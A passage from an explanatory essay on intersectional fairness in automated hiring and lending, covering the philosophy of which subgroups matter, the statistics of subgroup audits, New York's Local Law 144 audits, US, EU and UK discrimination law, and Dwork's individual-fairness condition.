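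The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen ties discrimination to *socially salient* groups. Roughly, a group is salient if perceived membership in it affects how people interact across a wide range of social settings. Race and sex meet this test, but eye colour usually doesn't.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain why a trait's social meaning might matter. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational, and it may be wrong, since the officer's job is to judge academic ability. But attached earlobes have no social meaning, so the rejection is unconnected to anyone's social standing. If people began steering children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes would acquire a social meaning, and rejecting someone for them would be objectionable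 in the way sex discrimination is.

Other philosophers, including Benjamin Eidelson, deny that discrimination requires a salient group. The applicant with attached earlobes has, after all, lost a place for no good reason. Salience also does little to settle which combinations of traits should count. Age, disability, race and sex are each salient, but it isn't obvious that people treat older disabled Black women as a distinct type, as they often do Black women.

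A shared history of disadvantage is easier to document. General Motors hired almost no Black women before 1970, which explains why almost all the Black women it employed lost their jobs under a seniority rule that ignored race and sex. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, borrow a comparison from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson. In a hundred-yard race, a runner with shackled legs has covered ten yards when the other runner has covered fifty. If the judges simply remove the shackles and let the race continue, the first runner is still forty yards behind.

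But a history test can't identify a group that software has only just begun to disadvantage. The applicants who kept getting low scores from Pymetrics for their style of play have no shared past and probably don't know they have anything in common. The test also covers only some people, whereas race and sex, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, classify everyone.

Computer scientists often leave out subgroups that have too little data. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression at issue. Before 1970, the GM plant employed one Black woman. An audit of its workforce that left out groups of fewer than 30 would have missed Black women, whom the company was keeping out.

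Himmelreich and colleagues face a related dilemma about verifying fairness. Leaving out small groups abandons many of the people whom intersectional fairness is meant to protect, but including them means that an auditor often has too little data to distinguish mistreatment from chance. Himmelreich and colleagues respond by setting out requirements for a solution. Their objections to existing measures, described earlier, suggest that a measure shouldn't discount small groups, discourage data collection or reward levelling down. They also treat the burden of proof as a moral choice, which sample size can't settle.

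The broadest of these stopping points covers every group that an auditor with limited computing power can identify, which is how Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose the groups for multicalibration. The auditor doesn't have to guess in advance who might suffer, and so could find the West Coast graduates without having thought of them. But this is a strange test of which groups matter morally, because a group would begin to count once the auditor had enough computing power to identify it.

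It also depends on what someone chose to record. Kong discusses Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, expects an alarm either way, because the scanner compares each passenger with a statistical norm for the chosen sex. The scanner's records could not reveal a high false alarm rate for Black nonbinary passengers, because the records have no such category.

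A group's salience and history are reasons to care about it, but sample size and computing power limit what an auditor can learn about it. A system can wrong people even when nobody can measure how it treats them. Kong treats the exclusion of small groups as a form of fairness gerrymandering. That criticism is reasonable if an auditor leaves these groups out and then certifies the system as fair, but not if the auditor reports that their treatment is unknown.

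### What subgroup figures leave out

Kong's main objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a list of groups. The term "intersectionality" originally described how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and Kong argues that computer scientists have reduced it to combinations of attributes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* presents its measure as informed by the study of interlocking systems of power, but Kong includes it among the approaches that only compare subgroups. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) takes up the same criticism.

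When face-analysis software has high error rates for darker-skinned women, an auditor might trace the errors to a shortage of photographs of them in the training data. Kong thinks the auditor should also ask why there was a shortage. Low-paid online workers collect many of the images and risk losing the work if they depart from instructions. Technology companies employ few Black women and few people who have studied racist and sexist stereotypes, so the developers may not notice the gap. Most of the people involved are just doing their jobs. More photographs would correct the error rates but leave those working arrangements unchanged.

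Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence gives an example that doesn't involve software. Some women's shelters required residents to speak English so that they could take part in therapy. Undocumented women also had reason not to call the police, who might have them deported. A shelter could compare its acceptance rates by race, language and immigration status, but the figures wouldn't include women who were too frightened to apply.

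Kong also argues that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and the software admits a third of each group, or ten white men and one Black woman. Kong thinks the programme may need to admit two or even all three of the women, because philosophy departments have long driven Black women away. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States. Someone could accept this history and still think admissions should depend on ability alone, so the argument needs a further premise about what admissions are for.

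Some harms involve no selection rate. Kong draws on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argued in 2019 that researchers on fair algorithms look for discrimination only in how things like jobs and university places are distributed. Safiya Noble found that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic websites. Nobody was rejected in that case, and Hoffmann doubts that an apology or a technical fix can repair an attack on people's dignity.

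Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question what the variables for race and sex represent. They use a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. Within departments, the gap mostly disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Researchers who use causal diagrams draw arrows from sex to choice of department and from both to admission. To find the "direct effect" of sex, they hold the department fixed in the model and change the applicant's sex.

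This calculation assumes *modularity*, meaning that a researcher can change one part of the diagram while the others keep working as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex. The association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so a model that removes it no longer describes the same category. They compare this to Catholicism, where belief in the resurrection is part of what the religion is rather than a cause of it. A researcher can find a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, but can't remove Catholicism's doctrines and still measure the effect of Catholicism.

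Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of résumé experiments like those described earlier make the same mistake. Changing the name on a résumé can still reveal that a model treats two candidates differently. But if they are right, it doesn't isolate the effect of race, because race also gives meaning to everything else on the page. Simple selection rates are safer, because a count of how many Black women an employer hired doesn't depend on a theory of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want researchers to use models. They propose diagrams of the social practices that make up a category, though this is more a research programme than a method an auditor could use now.

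### Replies to the critics

Foulds and Pan had already conceded part of Kong's case, warning that a mathematical definition of fairness on its own is a "band-aid", the same word Kong uses for equalising error rates. But they still defend parity as part of a remedy. Poverty and racism can lower students' grades, so a college that admits people based on accurately predicted grades may perpetuate that unfairness. A parity rule lets the college depart from the predictions without waiting for society to change.

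Kong agrees that parity between subgroups is a step forward, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much it achieves. Subgroup figures can also help people before anyone reforms the institutions behind them. After the *Gender Shades* audit, three companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, which benefited the women their software now classified correctly, whatever else the companies did.

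In reply to the regress, Gasdaglis and Madva suggest treating intersectionality as a *regulative ideal*, Immanuel Kant's term for a principle that guides an inquiry without predicting what it will find. In their view, researchers should proceed as if social categories always affect one another, with the aim of exposing and resisting injustice. They should then use evidence to determine whether two categories interact in a particular case, and may find that they don't.

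For example, in 2013, white women in the United States earned 78% as much as white men, Black men 75% and Black women 64%. If the gaps for race and sex added up, Black women would have earned about 53%. They earned more than that because the gap between men and women was 11 percentage points among Black workers, compared with 22 among white workers.

Splitting subgroups further can also matter, because an analysis by race and sex alone can miss differences that depend on sexual orientation. Gasdaglis and Madva describe an experiment in which Pedulla asked people to recommend starting salaries for applicants to a retail job. Participants suggested lower salaries for a straight Black man or a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man.

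The stated aim of resisting injustice also helps decide which subgroups to examine. Without that aim, a scholar could keep dividing white people into Australians, Scandinavians and Germans and never ask how whiteness differs for men and women, or for rich and poor. On this view, nobody has to claim that every split matters, so the regress is no longer a strong objection to the theory. It is still a practical problem for a company that wants to know when it has checked enough, because an ideal that keeps raising new questions doesn't define a point at which the company can stop.

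*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) gives developers more concrete advice. It recommends that they choose demographic labels for training by starting with knowledge of the setting and then checking their choice against the data. For evaluation, it recommends always using the full set of demographic attributes. A developer might therefore merge two small ethnic groups in training because the same patterns seem to hold for both, but would still report results for each separately.

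Wang and her co-authors also advise caution with common remedies for small groups. A developer who lacks photographs of Black women might generate artificial ones, but synthetic faces can have harmful historical parallels, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Wang and her co-authors suggest learning from groups that share an identity, so that data on Black men and white women improve the model's predictions for Black women. Like other methods that borrow data, this can mislead when race and sex interact. The "full set" of attributes also includes only those someone decided to collect, so the advice works best when the people choosing the categories know who is missing from them.

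### The same gap in two groups

In the pool of 1,000, the software selects 10 of the 50 Black women. Suppose it also selects 10 of the 50 people whose application numbers end in 07, 23, 48, 61 or 90. Both groups have a selection rate of 20%, compared with 50% overall, and both have a subgroup fairness score of 0.015. But how the auditor came to examine each group matters a great deal.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five endings from a hundred. If the software tossed a fair coin for every applicant, we would expect about 900 of those choices to contain ten or fewer selected people. An auditor who searches for an unlucky set of endings will therefore find one even when nothing is wrong. Some of the 40 rejected people may have been good candidates, and each may have a complaint, but their application numbers don't strengthen it.

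If an auditor instead decides to check Black women before seeing any results, the coin would almost never produce a rate that low for them. The gap is therefore strong evidence that the software, or the data behind it, works against them. It isn't yet proof of injustice, because fewer of these 50 women might have the skills the job requires. Even then, Kong would ask who had the chance to acquire those skills. The gap gives the employer a reason to find out whether the software is misjudging capable women, and whether its standard measures anything the job needs.

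If the software again selects only 20% of people with the same five endings among the next 1,000 applicants, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If a programming fault is losing part of their files, the employer has made an error and owes them a proper assessment, just as the admissions officer owes one to people with attached earlobes. But they won't face the same obstacle when they apply for a loan or a flat. Black women may well face it there too, which makes the same 30-point gap worse for them.

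The application numbers may also not be arbitrary. If the employer reserves those endings for people who apply through a job centre for disabled workers, the gap is evidence of discrimination against disabled workers. An auditor who dismissed the gap because nobody cares about application numbers would miss this evidence.

The same checks apply to Kong's West Coast graduates. If their disadvantage disappears among new applicants, it was probably a coincidence. If it persists because managers used to promote people from their own universities, the software has learned to predict favouritism instead of ability. The company should correct that even if nobody thinks of West Coast graduates as an oppressed group. If the men with West Coast degrees mostly came from poorer families, university may be a proxy for class, which the company had not thought to record.

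## What does the law require for intersectional subgroups?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, requires impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Few other laws specify which subgroups to check. American courts generally let a Black woman sue over discrimination against Black women, but federal agencies have never required employers to check for it. The European Union's highest court has refused to recognise some claims of discrimination on combined grounds.

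The rule in the City of New York's official code includes an invented audit of a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its figures:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White applicants | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
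| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

No category defined by sex or race alone has a ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Among the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below it, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The low ratio is weak evidence of bias, because a tool that gave them the same 52% chance as white men would still select seven or fewer about a quarter of the time.

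The auditor doesn't have to report that ratio. The rule lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 people counted. The published summary must still give their number, their selection rate and the reason for leaving them out, so a reader could calculate the ratio. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the department added this exclusion after public comments on an earlier draft.

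A 2% cutoff is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so a category of four people is above 2% and the auditor has to include it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out 1,900 Native American women, even though about 390 people per group are enough to detect a gap between rates of 50% and 40%.

The second example concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". For scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The ratio is 0.82 for all women and 0.65 for all Asian applicants. An employer with these results could keep using the tool. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the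 law requires an audit but no particular action in response. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### What the audit can miss

Black women are 5% of the pool of 1,000 applicants, so this rule would require the employer to publish their 20% selection rate and their impact ratio of 0.33 in an audit.

But the list covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A vendor could reject older or disabled Black women and select younger or non-disabled Black women instead without changing any published figure.

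The median rule can also miss disparities among the highest scores. If a tool puts half of every subgroup above the median but no Black women in the top tenth, every impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top tenth rejects all the Black women.

Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies, even if those companies used the tool for different types of jobs. Pymetrics's earlier analysis missed adverse impact on Black applicants because it pooled data across jobs. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own data, but that data could be a tiny share of the pool.

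The first example contains a mistake. Its table by race lists 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants as selected, but the rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 of 395. The second figures agree with the totals by sex, and using them would lower the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84.

### What employers have published

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

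The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties because one gives the score slightly less weight. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

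An employer with a bad audit also has a reason to keep it private. The penalty for withholding it is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing evidence of discrimination could expose the employer to a much more expensive lawsuit. The published audits may therefore make the tools employers use look better than they are.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men and women would have shown none of them.

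That figure is consistent with the seemingly better results in *Null Compliance*, where 96% of the ratios in the sampled audits were above 0.8. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so if each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, about 61% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Small categories also produce low ratios by chance, so neither figure measures how many tools are biased.

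The 2% exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants and for Native American and Alaska Native applicants. Missing data affected all groups. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't have data on the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes of most of them. The city doesn't let auditors guess the missing data from names or addresses.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x more applicants have no recorded race or sex, the group's true selection rate lies between

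s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them. In the city's first example, which has 250 unknown applicants, the selection rate for Native American or Alaska Native women could be anywhere from 2.6% to 96%. Across the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues used the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants were spread among groups in proportion to the known ones.

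Some audits contained little information. When an employer has too little data from actual use, the auditor may use "test data", and the city sets no standard for it. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, perhaps because they drew on the same pooled data. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate.

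### Enforcement in New York

The law was weakly enforced for its first two years. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a City Council committee that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new money for the work. The agency had received few complaints and preferred an "education-first" approach. Relying on complaints makes little sense, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people of the same race and sex.

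The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

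A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 with a larger budget. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) described settlements with delivery apps and fast-food franchisees, but no case under Local Law 144. By the autumn he had turned to AI, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. That is a law firm's forecast, and Levine's cases so far have mostly been about pay, fees and deceptive sales.

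The duty to report intersectional figures dates from the 2023 rule, not from any change in 2026. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its main page on the law, still linked only to the 2021 law, the rule and the 2023 answers. But the page also still had a notice that enforcement would begin in July 2023, so the lack of an amendment there is weak evidence that none was made. The council passed one related measure in 2026, City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

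### Combined claims in American courts

An audit can give a rejected applicant evidence, but she still needs a court that will accept a claim about her subgroup. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* rejected such a claim. But the Supreme Court had already dealt with something close to subset targeting in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). The company refused to hire women with preschool-age children but hired men with them. Women made up 70–75% of the applicants and 75–80% of the people hired, so their impact ratio was above 1. The Court nevertheless ruled that the company could not have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers.

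*Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) extended this reasoning to race and sex. The employer had passed over a Black woman and promoted a Black man. The trial court considered race and sex separately and found no discrimination. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if the employer treats Black men and white women fairly. The judges reasoned that if Title VII protects women with small children, it would be odd to leave Black women unprotected, since race is itself a protected characteristic. The law prohibits discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex "or" national origin, and the judges took "or" to cover any combination of these.

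The Ninth Circuit went further in *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994). Maivan Clech Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent, had applied to direct a law school's programme in Pacific and Asian legal studies. The trial court rejected part of her case because the selection committee had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals court reversed that decision, explaining that Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share. The court cited Crenshaw, who had made the same argument.

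Courts, like philosophers, have worried about where to stop combining characteristics. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. accepted *Jefferies* but let plaintiffs combine only two characteristics, so a Black woman could sue as a Black woman but not as an older Black woman. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), the Tenth Circuit let women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a Colorado casino bring a claim based on sex and age together, even though a different statute covers age.

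*Frappied* matters for software because the court allowed a claim of *disparate impact*, in which the plaintiff argues that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and that the employer can't justify it. She doesn't have to prove intent to discriminate. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A vendor that deliberately targets Black women commits disparate treatment, but an outsider will usually have only the selection rates, which are evidence of disparate impact.

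An employer can't always defeat a disparate-impact claim by pointing to good overall figures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could compete for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones, and argued that this result defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects individuals, and that generous treatment of some Black employees does not compensate others excluded by a discriminatory test.

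That principle closely matches the objection to subset targeting, but it doesn't cover every case. The test in *Teal* had a visible impact on Black candidates as a group. Software that selects half of all Black applicants and half of all women has no such impact, so a plaintiff would have to define her group as Black women and persuade the court to accept it. If a vendor has targeted a subset by district or browsing history, a plaintiff may have no protected group to name.

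California settled the question for its own courts with Senate Bill 1137, a 2024 statute that amended the state's civil rights, education and employment laws to cover any combination of protected characteristics from January 1, 2025. The legislature affirmed *Lam* and did not limit claims to two characteristics. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state regulators consider existing discrimination law fully applicable to automated decisions. A Black woman rejected by hiring software in California can therefore rely on both the statute and the regulators' position. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and add duties to notify people about AI use.

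### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order sets a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, this liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, and doing that is itself discrimination.

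In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC planned to close its remaining complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department repealed the parts of its regulations that prohibited recipients of federal money from using practices with a discriminatory effect. In 2026 it concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful, continuing the same policy.

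But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue their employers after the EEOC closes a complaint. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join him in a collective action on the age claim.

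Without the agencies, private plaintiffs have to find and pay for the statistical evidence themselves. This is especially hard for an intersectional subgroup, because an applicant knows her own result but not the selection rates of the other subgroups. New York's published audits could supply some of that evidence.

### The risk of correcting a model

An employer that finds a low selection rate for Black women can't simply raise their scores. The 1991 amendments to Title VII prohibit employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer might argue that a particular software score isn't such a test, but that would be an obvious risk.

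This conflicts with several methods from the research on fairness. In the loan example, multicalibration made the lender's predictions more accurate by changing scores according to the applicants' race and sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently on those grounds. A hiring system with a separate threshold for each subgroup has the same problem under Title VII. A man who lost a job because of such a correction would have a claim, whether he was Black or white. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to sue.

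Methods that use race and sex only in training are harder to classify. The fairness penalties of Kearns and colleagues, for instance, can produce a model that scores everyone by the same rule and never receives an applicant's race, but the developer has still considered race in choosing that rule.

The nearest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of two firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had expected promotions, holding that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

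An employer therefore takes less legal risk if it compares several models before using any of them and chooses one that predicts job performance well with smaller disparities. If it changes the outcome after applicants have their scores, it looks more like New Haven. Collecting better job-related information and more training data on Black women is safer still, because it can improve the model without treating anyone differently when decisions are made.

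None of this guarantees protection. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions did not concern employment, but opponents of race-conscious hiring have relied on its reasoning. An administration that objects to employers considering race at all might also object to a developer considering it when choosing between models. Measuring subgroup rates remains lawful, and New York requires it, so an employer there may have to publish a ratio for Black women but be unable to use race or sex directly to improve it.

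### The European Union

The EU's Court of Justice heard a combined claim in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a gay lecturer, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme provided one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, so neither he nor any other gay man his age could have met the condition.

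The court considered Parris's sexual orientation and then his age, and found no unlawful discrimination on either ground. It then held that the two together could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone. Its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had recommended the opposite conclusion because the rule's effect on Parris came from the combination of the two.

The court's reasoning resembles a marginal fairness test. Applied to the pool of 1,000 applicants, it would not examine the 20% rate for Black women. However, *Parris* concerned a directive on age and sexual orientation, and other directives cover sex and race, so the reasoning doesn't automatically apply here.

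EU legislators have since recognised intersectional discrimination in pay. The Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, covers discrimination based on sex together with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. National authorities may treat intersectional discrimination as an aggravating factor when they set penalties. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

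However, employers do not have to collect the data that would reveal such discrimination. The directive requires many of them to report pay gaps between women and men, but states that its definition of intersectional discrimination creates no duty to gather data on grounds other than sex. A company could have no overall gap between men and women, pay Black women less than everyone else, and still file an accurate report. A Black woman who suspected this would have a legal basis for a claim but might lack the data to support it.

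The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Under strict safeguards, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could make intersectional audits possible where privacy law would otherwise prevent them.

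The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a list of subgroups, and it ties the duty to discrimination that is already illegal. If *Parris* means that a purely intersectional disparity isn't discrimination, a developer could argue that it has no duty to look for one. These provisions don't yet bind developers. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

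### Britain's unused clause

Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would prohibit treating someone less favourably because of a combination of two protected characteristics, but no government has brought it into force. Parliament passed it after cases such as *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), in which the Court of Appeal required separate evidence of race discrimination and sex discrimination from an Asian woman who alleged both. In 2011 the government announced that it would not implement the section, to spare businesses the cost.

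Even if it were in force, it would be narrower than California's statute. It covers only two characteristics at a time, chosen from a list of seven that omits pregnancy and marriage. It compares the claimant with someone who has neither characteristic, so a Black woman would compare her treatment with a white man's. In the pool of 1,000, she would compare Black women's 20% with white men's 46%, although the widest gap is with Black men's 60%.

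Section 14 is also limited to direct discrimination, in which the combination of characteristics is a reason for the treatment. It could apply to a vendor that deliberately excluded Black women, but not to a model that used neither race nor sex and rejected most Black women because of a neutral rule. British law treats the second case as indirect discrimination.

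## Does treating similar people alike prevent subset targeting?

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals, so that nobody has to decide which groups to compare. Their criterion, *individual fairness*, requires a vendor to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task. A vendor that meets it cannot treat some people much worse than others who are similar, even if those people belong to a subgroup that no auditor has thought to check. But the criterion does not protect a subgroup whose members count as very different from everyone else.

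### The condition

A *similarity metric*, d, gives every pair of people a distance, here from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (so different that the vendor may treat them in completely different ways). How anyone would obtain such a metric is a separate problem. A decision rule M gives each person x a set of probabilities, M(x), one for each possible outcome. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

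D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the *statistical distance* between the two sets of probabilities, or half the sum of the absolute differences. For a yes-or-no decision, this is just the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Two applicants at distance 0.1 can have a 60% and a 50% chance of a job, but not a 60% and a 40% chance.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, still define individual fairness this way, but let outcomes differ by up to a constant multiple of the distance. If that multiple is 2, an employer can treat two applicants at distance 0.5 as differently as it likes.

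The condition limits how much two people's chances differ, but not which of them does better. Dwork and colleagues wanted to leave vendors this freedom, because one lender may want customers with good credit and another may want customers with poor credit.

### Why decisions involve chance

Suppose 101 applicants each have a different test score from 0 to 100, and each extra point adds 0.01 to the distance between two people. An employer that hires everyone with at least 60 points gives the applicant with 60 a 100% chance of a job and the applicant with 59 a 0% chance, although they are only 0.01 apart. Without randomness, every chance is either 0% or 100%, so the employer can treat similar applicants alike only by hiring everyone or no one. With randomness, it can raise the chance of a job by one percentage point for each extra test point.

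In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) study how to turn such probabilities into decisions. Their simplest method draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose probability is at least that high. Two people with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59 get different decisions only if the threshold falls between them, which happens 1% of the time. But because the decisions are random, the same person can get a different answer by applying again. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, also object that enough randomness turns selection into a lottery in which qualifications no longer matter. The condition allows this, since a lottery with equal odds always satisfies it.

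The vendor therefore needs to find the most useful rule that the condition permits. In the first section, an employer gave 100 applicants from each of two groups a score of either 0.8 or 0.3. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores, a good hire is worth 1 and a bad hire costs 1. Hiring a high scorer is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and hiring a low scorer is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. There are 100 people with each score, so if p and q are the chances for high and low scorers, the employer maximises

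100 × 0.6p − 100 × 0.4q, subject to |p − q| ≤ 0.5.

The best choice is p = 1 and q = 0.5, which is worth 40. Without the condition, the employer would hire only high scorers and gain 60. Choosing p and q under the condition is a *linear program*, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all linear in the unknowns. Standard software can solve such problems efficiently. If each of 1,000 applicants had a different chance of being hired, there would be 499,500 pairs to constrain.

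Dwork and colleagues did not trust vendors to do this themselves. In their scheme, a data owner such as an ad network solves the program and places each person in a category. The vendor can tell the network its preferences, but learns only each person's category. However the vendor uses the category, it cannot make two people's chances differ by more than the distance between them.

### Applying the condition to the advertisement

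In the advertisement example, the vendor showed the ad to interested members of the protected group S and uninterested people outside it. Suppose the metric measures only interest in the product. Two people with the same level of interest are then at distance 0, so they must have the same chance of seeing the ad, whether or not they belong to S. The vendor can't show the ad to interested members of S while withholding it from equally interested outsiders, or show it to uninterested outsiders while withholding it from equally uninterested members of S.

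Suppose the metric also depends on neighbourhood, and members of S live in different neighbourhoods from everyone else. If that difference alone puts two people at distance 1, the vendor can treat members of S and outsiders as differently as it likes. This permits the original scheme again, even though the ad, the audience and the vendor's motives haven't changed.

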